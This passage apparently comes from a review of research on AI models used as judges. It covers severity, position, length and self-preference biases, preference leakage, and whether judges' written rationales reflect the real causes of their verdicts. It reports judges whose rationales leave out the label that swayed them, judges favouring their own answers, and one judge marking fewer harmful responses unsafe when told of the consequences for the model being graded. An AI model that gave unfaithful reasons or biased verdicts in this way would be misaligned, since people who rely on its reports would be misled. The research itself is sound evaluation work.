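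On the ENEM essays, Llama 3.3 70B gave scores averaging 30 points above the human marks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave scores averaging 189 points below them, a spread of 219 points. The other ten judges were in between. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 changed no judge's average by more than 9 points, so random sampling doesn't explain the spread.

Correlation with human marks doesn't measure severity, because subtracting 100 points from every essay's score leaves the correlation unchanged. All 12 judges had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56. Their differences in severity show up when there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays would pass on the human marks but failed on the scores from Amazon's Nova Lite.

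Trained human examiners can agree much more closely than the judge models. Two examiners marked each English essay, and their averages differed by about 1% of the scale, while the judges' averages were spread over 15% to 33% of it. Eleven judges will tend to spread more widely than two people, but after allowing for this, Sunkavalli still found the judges 8 to 15 times as spread out.

A judge's severity also depends on the prompt. Rewording a Portuguese rubric left the judges' order from lenient to harsh mostly unchanged (Kendall's tau of 0.89), but rewording an English one changed it considerably (0.56). A correction for severity calculated with one rubric may therefore not suit another.

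#### When the judge is replaced

Sunkavalli compared five older models with their successors on the ENEM essays. The average mark fell by 133 points from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, by 71 from Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Maverick, and by 19 from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6. It rose by 125 points from Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite and by 45 from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5. The direction can reverse within a family, as it did with Sonnet, so the effect of one upgrade doesn't predict the effect of the next. If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two equally good year groups, its average mark would fall by 133 points.

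For leaderboards, a judge's inconsistency matters if it changes the order of the models. In Ayyagari's study, switching the judge from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 reversed the order of about 5 of 45 pairs of models on Arena-Hard. Rerunning the same version typically reversed about 2.

These were changes between named versions, which a user can anticipate. A provider can also change how it runs a model without changing the name, and the five comparisons can't separate the effect of a new model from that of new serving software. Sunkavalli suggests re-marking a fixed set of essays on a schedule. With 20 essays, this would detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, but detecting the 19-point shift would take about 100 essays. Users can't always keep using an old version, as the provider withdrew Sonnet 4 from Sunkavalli's account partway through the study.

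### Dividing up the variation

*Generalizability theory*, a branch of educational measurement, splits the variation in scores according to where it comes from. Suppose several judges mark the same essays several times. A single mark is then the overall average plus several adjustments: one for the essay, one for the judge's severity, one for how that judge reacts to that essay in particular, and one for the run. The theory estimates how much each adjustment varies. Sunkavalli's estimates for the ENEM essays were:

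| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between essays on the same topic | 13,716 | 56.7% |
| Differences between topics | 836 | 3.5% |
| Judge's severity | 4,048 | 16.7% |
| Judge's reaction to particular topics | 245 | 1.0% |
| Judge's reaction to particular essays | 3,471 | 14.3% |
| Differences between runs | 1,877 | 7.8% |

Repeated runs are essential because, as Stanford AIMS Lab explains, a single run isn't enough to distinguish a judge's particular response to an item from chance.

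The estimates show what a better design would gain. A *generalizability coefficient* is the share of variance that comes from the things being measured, here the essays, once the errors that matter for the purpose are counted. For ranking essays on the same topic, severity doesn't matter if the same judge marks them all. With n judges and r runs each, the coefficient is

G = 13,716 / (13,716 + 3,471 / n + 1,877 / (n × r))

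One judge marking each essay once gives 0.72. Ten runs of the same judge raise this to 0.79, and even unlimited runs reach only 0.80, because repetition doesn't remove that judge's particular reactions. Three judges each marking every essay once reach 0.88.

A judge's reliability depends on how its marks will be used. If they will be compared with a fixed pass mark, the judge's severity also counts as error, and the coefficient for one judge and one run falls to 0.59. If the only question is whether a judge would repeat its own marks, neither its severity nor its particular reactions count as error. On that basis, nine of the 12 judges reached 0.80 with one run and the other three with two. A judge can therefore have a reliability above 0.80 even if its marks are a poor guide to another judge's.

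### A model of how ratings arise

The calculation above treats the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. On a short rating scale that may be wrong, because a judge may give 4 freely and 5 hardly ever. The *graded response model*, which comes from the analysis of exams, avoids the assumption. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, applied it to seven judges. The model gives the probability that an answer receives a rating of at least k:

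P(rating ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ)))

Here θ is the answer's underlying quality as reflected in the judge's ratings. The threshold βₖ is the quality at which the judge is as likely to rate the answer k or higher as below k. The slope α describes how sharply the judge separates answers on either side of a threshold. Suppose α is 2, the threshold for a 4 is 0.5 and the threshold for a 5 is 1.5. An answer with θ = 1 then has a 73% chance of getting at least a 4 and a 27% chance of getting a 5, so its chance of getting exactly 4 is 46%.

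Choi and colleagues varied the prompts instead of resending identical ones. Each prompt had four versions: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks, and one with a few words replaced by synonyms. Each version has its own α and thresholds, but an answer's θ is the same in all four. They then calculated two measures of consistency.

*Prompt consistency*, written C_V, measures how much the range of quality covered by a rating changes between versions of the prompt. For each of the four versions, Choi and colleagues calculate how much quality (θ) varies among answers with the same rating, then average this over the ratings. C_V is the standard deviation of the four averages divided by their mean. They accept values up to 0.10.

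*Marginal reliability*, written ρ, compares the differences between answers with the uncertainty about each one. It equals the variance of the estimated θ values divided by the sum of that variance and the average uncertainty, also expressed as a variance. At 0.70, the lowest value accepted, 30% of that sum is uncertainty.

A judge can pass one test and fail the other. GPT-4o passed both when it graded the factual consistency of news summaries, with a C_V of 0.05 and a ρ of 0.91. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a similar C_V of 0.07 on the same task, but its ρ was only 0.55. When Gemini graded images, its ρ was at least 0.92, but its C_V ranged from 1.00 to 1.32, so small changes in wording greatly changed how it used the scale. None of the seven judges passed both tests on every criterion.

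Choi and colleagues suggest a more detailed rubric when C_V is too high and a different rating scale when ρ is too low. In their conference slides, moving to a five-point scale raises Gemini 2.5 Flash's average ρ for grading dialogue from 0.81 to 0.92 on the three criteria that appear both before and after the change. The overall averages exaggerate the improvement, showing a rise from 0.71 to 0.92, because the 0.71 covers five criteria, including two yes-or-no ones, and the 0.92 covers only three.

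C_V also doesn't measure changes in how harshly the judge grades. If a reworded prompt lowered every rating by one point, answers that shared a rating before would still share one, and C_V would be zero.

### Errors that repeat

A judge that always favours the answer shown first can be perfectly repeatable, just as a scale can consistently read two kilos heavy. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that two judges with the same bias will also agree with each other.

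In Sunkavalli's data, repeating the grading does little to reduce such an error. Averaged over three runs, Sonnet 4.6's marks typically differed from the human marks by 243 points (the root of the mean squared difference). If its runs varied as much as the average judge's, averaging unlimited runs would reduce that to about 242.

Adding judges helps only with errors that differ between them. Eleven of the 12 judges were harsher than the human markers, and the average of all 12 was 88 points below the human marks. The human marks are themselves an imperfect standard, because they came from ENEM essay-correction websites that did not identify their markers. The variance table doesn't reflect the 88-point gap, because an error shared by every judge in every run adds nothing to any of its rows.

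## What moves a verdict besides the quality of the answer

Researchers find errors that a judge repeats on every run by changing something that should not affect the verdict, such as the order of the answers, and checking whether the verdict changes. A preference for the first answer mostly cancels out if every target comes first equally often. A preference for long answers always helps the target that writes more, and a judge's preference for its own writing helps only the judge model itself and perhaps related models.

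### Position

Norman and colleagues gave 21 judge models the human-labelled pairs of answers from MT-Bench in both orders. Without position bias, the answer shown first should win half the time, so they define the bias as the distance between its win rate and 0.5. The bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. A model's provider is a poor predictor of its bias, since Gemini 2.5 Flash, also from Google, had a bias of 0.125.

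Norman and colleagues predicted a bias below 0.05 for three judges built to reason before answering. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro was below that, at 0.038. GPT-5.4 had a bias of 0.083 and DeepSeek V3.2 had 0.094. But the researchers turned off or limited the models' reasoning to keep the judges comparable, so these results don't show how reasoning would affect the bias.

They also ran most of the judges several times. In the table, repeatability is the agreement between runs, corrected for chance, where 1 means identical verdicts.

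| Judge | Position bias | Verdicts changed by swapping | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 0.958 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 0.888 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.041 | 12.3% | 0.935 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 0.932 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 12.2% | 0.988 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 18.9% | 0.992 |

Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge and the most biased. To see how a judge can be both, suppose it compares 100 pairs of answers in both orders. On 81 pairs it picks the same answer both times, and on the other 19 it picks whichever answer comes first. If it returns the same 200 verdicts on every run, it is perfectly repeatable, but the first answer still wins 81 + 38 = 119 of the 200 comparisons, or 59.5%.

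The example also shows a problem with the published figures. Swapping the answers changes the verdict on 19% of the example's pairs, about the same as for Qwen 3 8B, but its bias is 0.095, about half the 0.192 published for Qwen. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash don't fit the stated formula either. Norman and colleagues may have included ties in the total, or reported the gap between the win rates of the first and second answers. The largest biases may therefore be smaller than they look.

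A judge with low position bias can still change its verdicts when the order of the answers is swapped. Swapping changed 18.1% of MiniMax M2.7's verdicts, but the changes went almost equally in both directions and so mostly cancelled out. Some of them were probably ordinary inconsistency, since this judge was also less likely than the others in the table to give the same verdict when a comparison was repeated.

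The bias also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had only a modest bias on MT-Bench. But on the news summaries in the SummEval dataset, *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 comparisons in which Haiku's verdict depended on the order of the summaries. Haiku chose the summary shown second both times in 794 of them and the one shown first both times in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such comparisons and a much weaker preference for the summary shown second.

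Position bias tends to be worse on harder comparisons. Swapping the order of the answers changed an average of 9.9% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 17.3% on JudgeBench, a set of 350 difficult items with objectively correct answers. The share rose from 12.7% to 38.0% for GPT-4o-mini but fell from 3.8% to 2.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that position bias is strongest when two answers are close in quality.

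A small change to the Bradley-Terry model shows why. As *DIAL* (2026) points out, the model can include an order effect. One way is to multiply the strength of whichever answer comes first by a number g:

P(X wins when shown first) = gx / (gx + y)

With g = 3 and two equally strong answers, X wins 75% of the time when it comes first and 25% when it comes second. If X is nine times as strong as Y, it wins 96% of the time when first and 75% when second. The same order effect therefore changes X's win rate by 50 percentage points for the equal pair and 21 for the unequal one.

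#### What swapping removes

The usual remedy is to count a pair as a tie if the verdict changes when the order of the answers is swapped, but this can discard a lot of information. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 verdicts from four families of open-weight judges: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs overall and in 78.8% of the pairs Gemma judged.

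Random inconsistency alone can't produce such rates, because it would make the two verdicts differ at most half the time. The first answer won 77.8% of all comparisons, so nearly all the changes must have favoured the first position. Counting the pairs whose verdicts changed as ties removes the position effect, but it also removes any weaker preference the judge had between the two answers.

Swapping can lower accuracy when one answer is objectively better. On adversarial items from LLMBar, a test of whether judges can tell which answer follows an instruction, *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that swapping lowered three judges' accuracy by 6.5 to 11.1 percentage points. This is probably because a tie can't be correct on such an item. Averaging the judge's token probabilities over the two orders, as Wang and colleagues do, keeps more of the information. Developers can also train a judge to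 be less sensitive to order by rewarding it for giving the same verdict in both orders.

### Length

Longer answers often contain more useful information, so a judge that picks them more often isn't necessarily biased. For each of the 21 judges they tested, Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in the two answers' lengths and the judge's verdict.

They contrast this with research from around 2023, in which style and length accounted for 20–40% of the variance in verdicts. The two figures are on different scales, because the share of variance explained is the square of the correlation. The earlier 20–40% corresponds to correlations of about 0.45 to 0.63, while a correlation of 0.011 explains about 0.01% of the variance. On the face of it, length bias has almost disappeared.

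A judge can be biased toward longer answers even when the correlation between length and its verdicts is near zero. Suppose the longer answer is better in 40 of 100 pairs and the shorter one in 60. The judge gets all 40 right, but in 10 of the 60 it wrongly picks the longer answer because of its length. It therefore picks the longer answer in 50 of the 100 pairs, and if the length differences are similar in size, the correlation is about zero. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) uses a measure that would detect this bias, which is accuracy when the longer answer is better minus accuracy when the shorter one is. Here that is 100% − 83%, or 17 points.

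The same paper shows how much the mix of test pairs can affect a judge's measured accuracy. It tested a related preference, for answers that seem more informative, in judges that grade answers to questions about images. These judges were more than 65% accurate when the more informative answer was misleading in 32% of pairs. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell to just above chance.

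*Judging the Judges* tested the effect of length by adding filler to answers. Three judges preferred the padded versions, with bias scores from +0.24 to +0.44. Claude preferred the shorter versions (−0.12), and GPT-4o had almost no preference (−0.04). When the shorter answer was truncated, every judge chose the complete one at least 88% of the time. A judge that penalises filler and rewards completeness could show almost no correlation between length and verdict, even though length affects many of its verdicts.

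*MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that some judges grading answers about images also strongly preferred a wordier answer with the same meaning, and that wordiness affected them more than answer order did.

Norman and colleagues used one rubric on one benchmark, and they warn against concluding that length bias has disappeared. A padding test would show whether a particular judge has this bias under the rubric in use. Some leaderboards adjust for length after judging, as AlpacaEval 2 does with its length-controlled win rates.

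### A judge grading its own answers

In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that models could recognise their own news summaries, and that models with stronger self-recognition also preferred their own summaries more strongly when acting as judges. They suggested that recognition partly caused the preference.

A judge can also choose its own answer without favouring itself, for two ordinary reasons. The first is that its answer may really be better. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) allows for this by subtracting a separate "gold" judgment of each answer's quality from the score the judge gives its own answer. The second is that the question may be too hard for the judge. A model that answered a question wrongly may be unable to tell its wrong answer from a right one, and it will then choose its own fairly often.

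Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separate these explanations. They start with the probability that a judge votes for its own answer over a reference model's answer and subtract the share of questions on which its answer really is better. The difference, which they call bias, has two parts:

bias = (1 − a) × w − a × (1 − r)

Here a is the share of questions on which the judge's answer is better, w is the average probability that the judge picks its own answer when that answer is worse, and r is the average probability that it does so when its answer is better. The first part reflects how often the judge picks its own answer when it is worse, and the second reflects how often it fails to pick its own answer when it is better.

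Suppose a judge has the better answer on 60% of questions, and picks its own answer with probability 0.80 on those and 0.45 on the rest. Overall, it picks its own answer with probability 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.66, so its bias is 0.66 − 0.60 = 0.06. The formula gives the same result by subtracting unrecognised merit (0.6 × 0.20 = 0.12) from unearned credit (0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18). A judge that chose at random would have more unearned credit (0.4 × 0.50 = 0.20), even though it had no preference for its own answers.

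Measuring unearned credit therefore requires a comparison. For each question the judge got wrong, Roytburg and colleagues also have the judge compare another model's wrong answer with the same reference answer used for its own. If the judge picks its own wrong answers with probability 0.45 and the other model's with probability 0.41, only the difference of 0.04 counts as self-preference.

They applied this control to the experiments of four earlier studies. The table gives some of the results. On open-ended tasks, "wrong" means the answer was worse than the reference answer.

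| Judge and task | Vote for own wrong answer | Vote for another model's wrong answer | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, following instructions | 43.5% | 20.6% | 22.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | 37.6% | 32.7% | 4.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, mathematics | 30.6% | 35.7% | −5.1 |
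| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

Measured self-preference fell by an average of 89.6% across the 50 combinations of judge and dataset outside news summaries, leaving 10.4% as possible self-preference. In their introduction, Roytburg and colleagues present the 89.6% as the part that the judge's uncertainty accounts for, and their results support this. Their abstract instead links the figure to the results that stayed statistically significant.

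That average understates the remaining bias for some judges because it includes reductions of more than 100%, where a judge preferred the other model's wrong answers to its own. Capping these at 100% lowers the average to about 85%. Including the news summaries, 28 of 54 combinations still had statistically significant self-preference, often in larger models. The Qwen figure for mathematics is based on only 20 wrong answers, but the same model also had a 19.3-point difference on general knowledge.

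The control has its own weakness, because it matches answers only by whether they lost to the same reference. One wrong answer could still be much better than the other. This may explain the GPT-4 result, since the comparison summaries came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. On open-ended tasks, the control also relied on other models to decide which answers were worse. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) acknowledges that most reported self-preference may come from measurement problems, but describes the cause of the rest as unsettled.

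#### Pairs of equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to remove differences in quality before models judged their own answers. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and two outside judges, GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each model then compared its own answer with those that counted as equal to it, seeing each pair in both orders.

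Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer both times in 74.1% of these pairs. To estimate what would happen without self-preference, Yang and colleagues also gave it pairs of equally good answers from other models and marked one answer in each pair as the target. It picked the target both times in 43.4% of pairs. Its self-preference is the difference, 30.7 percentage points.

At the other extreme, Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own answer in 19.3% of pairs and the target in 42.2%, which gives a score of −0.229. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three had little or no bias. Bias may change between versions of a model: DeepSeek-V3-0324 scored 0.024 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.226. Skill at judging did not prevent bias, since LongCat was the best of the 20 at picking the winner when one answer was clearly better.

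Subtracting the baseline doesn't fully remove a judge's general preferences, such as for a certain style, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. The marked answers come from many models, so they are no more likely to have the judge's preferred style than the answers they compete with, while the judge's own answers may have it nearly every time. A model that writes short lists and scores short lists highly whoever wrote them would therefore seem to favour itself. The pairs are also only roughly equal, because the two outside judges' scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than the 0.25 allowed between the answers in a pair.

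Yang and colleagues tried a different prompt on four models with high self-preference. It asked the judge to choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority of those choices decided the verdict. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average. Most of that came from LongCat, which had a 69.9% reduction, so the other three must have averaged less than 20%. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict sometimes increased the bias slightly, and Roytburg and colleagues also found that reasoning gave inconsistent results.

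#### Own words or own opinions

If a judge favours its own answers because it recognises them, disguising them should reduce this preference. Mahbub and Feng (2025) tested this in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, using multiple-choice questions about long passages. Five models answered the questions and explained their choices, and each then judged its own answers against the others'. The answer key showed when a judge chose its own wrong answer over a right one. In these cases, recognising an answer as its own correlated with preferring it at 0.63.

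Mahbub and Feng then replaced two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. The judges recognised their answers less often and chose their own wrong answers less often. A drop in answer quality probably doesn't explain this, because the edit had much less effect on judges that had written neither answer, and human raters considered the original and edited versions equally good.

A more thorough disguise instead increased the judge's preference for its own wrong answers. In this test, the judge first paraphrased its competitor's answer so that both answers were in its own style. Mahbub and Feng conclude that when the styles match, the judge picks the answer it agrees with. This preference would be hard to remove, because a judge that gets a question wrong will tend to mark the same wrong answer as right, whoever wrote it.

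A further test paired each model's chosen option with the other model's explanation. The three stronger judges accepted the competitor's correct option more often when it came with their own explanation. Style therefore had some effect even when it worked against the judge's original answer.

### Relatives and students

A judge may also favour models from its own family. Awuni and colleagues found that comparing a judge's support for its own family's answers with its support for other families' answers is a misleading way to measure this, because the gap also reflects how strong the answers are. A Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 16.0 points more support than it gave other families' answers, while a Yi judge gave Yi's answers 0.4 points less. But of the four families tested, Qwen had the strongest answers and Yi had the weakest. Across the four families, the gap had a correlation of 0.95 with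 the strength of the answers.

They therefore kept the answers the same and changed the judge. In the table, a win in both orders counts as 100% support and a split verdict as 50%. The differences come from unrounded figures.

| Answers from | Support from same-family judge | Average support from the other three | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
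| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

The average difference of 6.7 points is larger than eight of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the top ten of one version of AlpacaEval 2. It probably understates the preference, because more than half of the pairs had split verdicts and counted as ties. If all judges had split equally often, the difference on the remaining pairs would be about 15 points.

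Familiarity may explain part of the family effect. The judges assigned about twice as much probability to each token of text from their own model family as to each token from other families. Adjusting for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, although that doesn't prove that familiarity caused the effect.

#### Preference leakage

A judge can favour a model from another company if that model learned from the judge's outputs. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They used each set of answers to train separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B. The three original models then judged the trained copies against each other.

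Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 60% against Gemini's student, while Gemini gives GPT-4o's student 40%. GPT-4o's figure is 20% above the two judges' average of 50%. Gemini's figure for its own student is likewise 20% above the average. The *preference leakage score* is the mean of these two percentages, here 20%. Both judges grade the same students, so a real difference in quality between the students can't produce the gap.

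With Mistral students, the score was 23.6% when the judges were GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% when they were Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% when they were GPT-4o and Llama. The pattern was the same with Qwen students. All the high scores involve Gemini, so the effect depends on the pair of judges. The score also can't detect a preference that both judges share.

Li and colleagues then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data:

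| Judge's relation to the model that wrote the data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Data from a model trained on the judge's outputs | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The score rose with the share of the student's training data that came from the related model, with no clear safe level. It also depended on the training method, falling from 23.6% to 5.2% when the related model only chose between pairs of answers for the student to learn from.

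Recognition doesn't seem to explain these results. When Li and colleagues asked the judges to identify their students' answers, the judges did about as well as guessing or worse. A small text classifier could tell the three kinds of student apart 82.4% of the time, so the students had picked up distinctive features. In a later test with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing their formatting cut it to 9.8%.

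Li and colleagues also compared remedies on human-labelled pairs, using GPT-4 to judge models trained on its outputs. They counted how often GPT-4 wrongly chose the related model and subtracted how often it wrongly rejected that model. The gap was 17.8 points without a remedy, 15.6 when the judge reasoned step by step, and 18.7 when they paraphrased the answers. Adjusting the judge's scores with a held-out set reduced the gap to 7.3. Evaluators could avoid the problem by choosing an unrelated judge, but they often can't tell which judges are unrelated because most developers don't disclose their training data.

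## Do the judge's written reasons explain its verdict?

The rationale is the easiest part of an evaluation trace to read, so people often use it to check the rest. Zheng and colleagues named scalability and explainability as the two key benefits of judge models. If a judge chose an answer because it came first, or because a related model wrote it, a reader might hope to see some sign of that in the rationale.

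A rationale is *faithful* if it states what caused the verdict. It can be true and sensible without being faithful. Suppose a judge sees two answers, one labelled as written in 2025 and the other in 1950. It picks the 2025 answer and writes that this answer is clearer and more complete, which may well be true. But if someone swaps the labels and the judge now picks the other answer and gives the same reasons, then the date decided the verdict, and neither rationale mentions it, though each looks fine by itself.

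A judge's reasons can affect its verdict only if it writes them before the verdict, and even then the label may already have affected which reasons it wrote.

Asking a second model whether a rationale is convincing doesn't help much. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three judge models rated explanations that other models had written for denied requests. They gave 84–89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness, but a faithful explanation would outscore an unfaithful one only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *C2-Faith* (2026) found that judges overrate reasoning with missing steps, and *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) found that even strong judges can fall for well-written but misleading reasoning.

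### Swapping false labels

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, added false labels to answers to test whether judges' written reasons reflect what influenced their verdicts. Their six judges were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3 70B. Each judge compared 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench, a creative writing benchmark.

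After the two answers, the prompt included a label for each, such as a date of 2025 for response 1 and 1950 for response 2. The judge returned its choice and then a brief reason. The researchers repeated the comparison with only the labels swapped. They also tested labels for the source (human, expert, language model or unknown) and for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education.

They measured the share of rationales that mention the label, called the *cue acknowledgment rate*, and the *verdict shift rate*, which they define as the share of verdicts that change after the swap. Their tables, however, give the net change. If a judge picks response 1 in 65 of 100 pairs when that response has the 2025 label and in 35 when it has the 1950 label, the net shift is 30 points. At least 30 verdicts changed, and possibly more, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

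| Judge | Label | Dataset | Verdict shift (points) | Rationales mentioning the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Date | ELI5 | 30 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Date | ELI5 | 32 | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | Date | LitBench | 29 | 5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Date | LitBench | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Education | LitBench | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | Ethnicity | ELI5 | −3 | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Ethnicity | ELI5 | 0 | 25% |

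Date labels shifted GPT-4o's and Qwen3-235B's verdicts by about the same amount on ELI5, but only Qwen's rationales mentioned the labels. Qwen's mention rate fell from 57% on ELI5 to 5% on the stories, although its verdicts shifted almost as much. Rationales also mentioned ethnicity labels, which produced almost no net shift. How often a judge mentions a label is therefore a poor guide to how much the label affects its verdicts.

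With gender labels, the net shift in verdicts ranged from −6 to 4 points, and the judge's written reasons never mentioned the labels. These shifts are small enough to be chance. If 10% of verdicts change at random, half in each direction, the standard error of the net shift over 100 pairs is about 3 points.

Preferring newer answers isn't always a mistake, since an explanation from 1950 may be out of date. But if the judge used the date for that reason, a faithful rationale would mention it. The judge may have left the date out partly because the prompt asked only for a brief explanation of why the chosen response was better. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming a hint. A short rationale has to leave things out, and the reasons it gives may also have influenced the verdict. Still, someone checking for bias most needs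 to know the cause that was left out.

Counting mentions is also error-prone. The same paper notes that a model may repeat a hint only to reject it, so its researchers used a model to find the cases where the hint was said to have influenced the answer. When they checked the flagged cases against human labels, only 36% of those flagged by gpt-oss-20b were correct, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. Marioriyad and colleagues don't describe how they identified mentions. Their method may have missed some paraphrases, but it found many mentions in Qwen's rationales, so it probably didn't miss all of GPT-4o's.

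### Tests on newer judges

Most of those six judges date from 2024, but newer ones also respond to irrelevant cues. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) ran twelve bias tests on five judges from 2026. The median judge changed 9.7 of every 100 verdicts beyond what chance would produce, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, ten judge models, most of them from 2026, scored sets of story elements such as characters and settings. The prompt described each set as either the judge's own selection or another language model's. This label changed the average score by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, regardless of the set's true source.

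Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, had GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon score the writing in four documents and changed only the stated filename. The average effects were mostly no larger than 0.1 to 0.2 points out of 10, but effects on individual documents were sometimes larger. Argon scored documents "from Chen" 0.05 points lower on average than those "from Sergey", but the difference was +0.24 on one document and −0.35 on another. The small ethnicity shifts in the table above could also be averages of larger effects on individual answers that partly cancel out. Popov's judges returned only a number, so this experiment can't show whether they would have mentioned the filename in a written explanation.

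Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, tested a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a judge that writes out its reasoning before its verdict. They added a sentence to its prompt about what would happen to the model being graded. When the prompt stated that high-scoring models would go to millions of users, the share of subtly harmful responses that the judge marked unsafe fell from 33.1% to 23.3% on one benchmark. Most other shifts in this judge's verdicts were much smaller.

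Gupta and colleagues report that a keyword search found no mention of the consequences in 4,560 reasoning texts. This is surprising because the keywords included "production", "consequence" and "permanently", which should turn up by chance somewhere in thousands of texts about harmful requests. The detailed results for this judge also cover only 3,460 judgments, not 4,560. The search may have failed or missed some of the text, so its result is weak evidence that the judge never mentioned the consequences.

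#### Judges that can check the facts

A judge with tools can run code or query a database, and its rationale can cite what it found. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave four such judges a false note that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned 11% of the verdicts that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had got right without it, 24% of Qwen3-235B's, 28% of GPT-OSS-120B's and 38% of Claude Opus 4.7's. Each verdict was the majority of three runs, so random variation between runs probably explains few of these reversals.

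The judge stated the cause of its verdict in some of its rationales. In one case, it confirmed that a target had correctly moved all 200 customer records into a database but still failed the work, writing "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence."

In another case, the task required a link to a Wikipedia page, and the target's answer named the page in a footnote without giving its address. The judge accepted the footnote in all three runs without the note, but failed the answer in all three runs with it, on the grounds that the address was missing. Either reading is defensible, so someone who saw only the second rationale would have no reason to suspect that the note had affected the verdict.

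### Anchored verdicts and anchored explanations

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, separate two effects that a label can have. If the texts stay the same, a label that is irrelevant to their quality should change neither the verdict nor the explanation:

P(verdict | texts, label) = P(verdict | texts)

E[φ(explanation) | texts, label] = E[φ(explanation) | texts]

Here φ is any measurable feature of the explanation, such as how often it praises expertise, and E is its average value. *Outcome anchoring* means the first equation fails, and *rationale anchoring* means the second fails. Qwen3-235B's response to ethnicity labels looks like rationale anchoring with little or no outcome anchoring. Even if both equations hold, an explanation may not be faithful, because a judge could ignore every label and still give reasons unrelated to its choice.

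Tapwal and colleagues tested five small judges, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on 1,000 comparisons of summaries. In most tests, both summaries were paraphrases by the same model, so they were nearly equal in quality. Two people checked 100 pairs; one called 94 of them ties and the other 92. The judges saw the pairs under five conditions: with no labels, with one summary labelled as a language model's and the other as an older method's, with those labels swapped, with meaningless badges, and with the swapped labels followed by the original ones.

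The researchers also compared three prompts. The first asked for a verdict and a short explanation, and the second added four criteria. The third, called *Proof-Before-Preference*, made the judge write notes with quotations first. The judge then scored the summaries from those notes, which it could no longer change, and gave its verdict last. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B as wins for summary 1, wins for summary 2 and ties.

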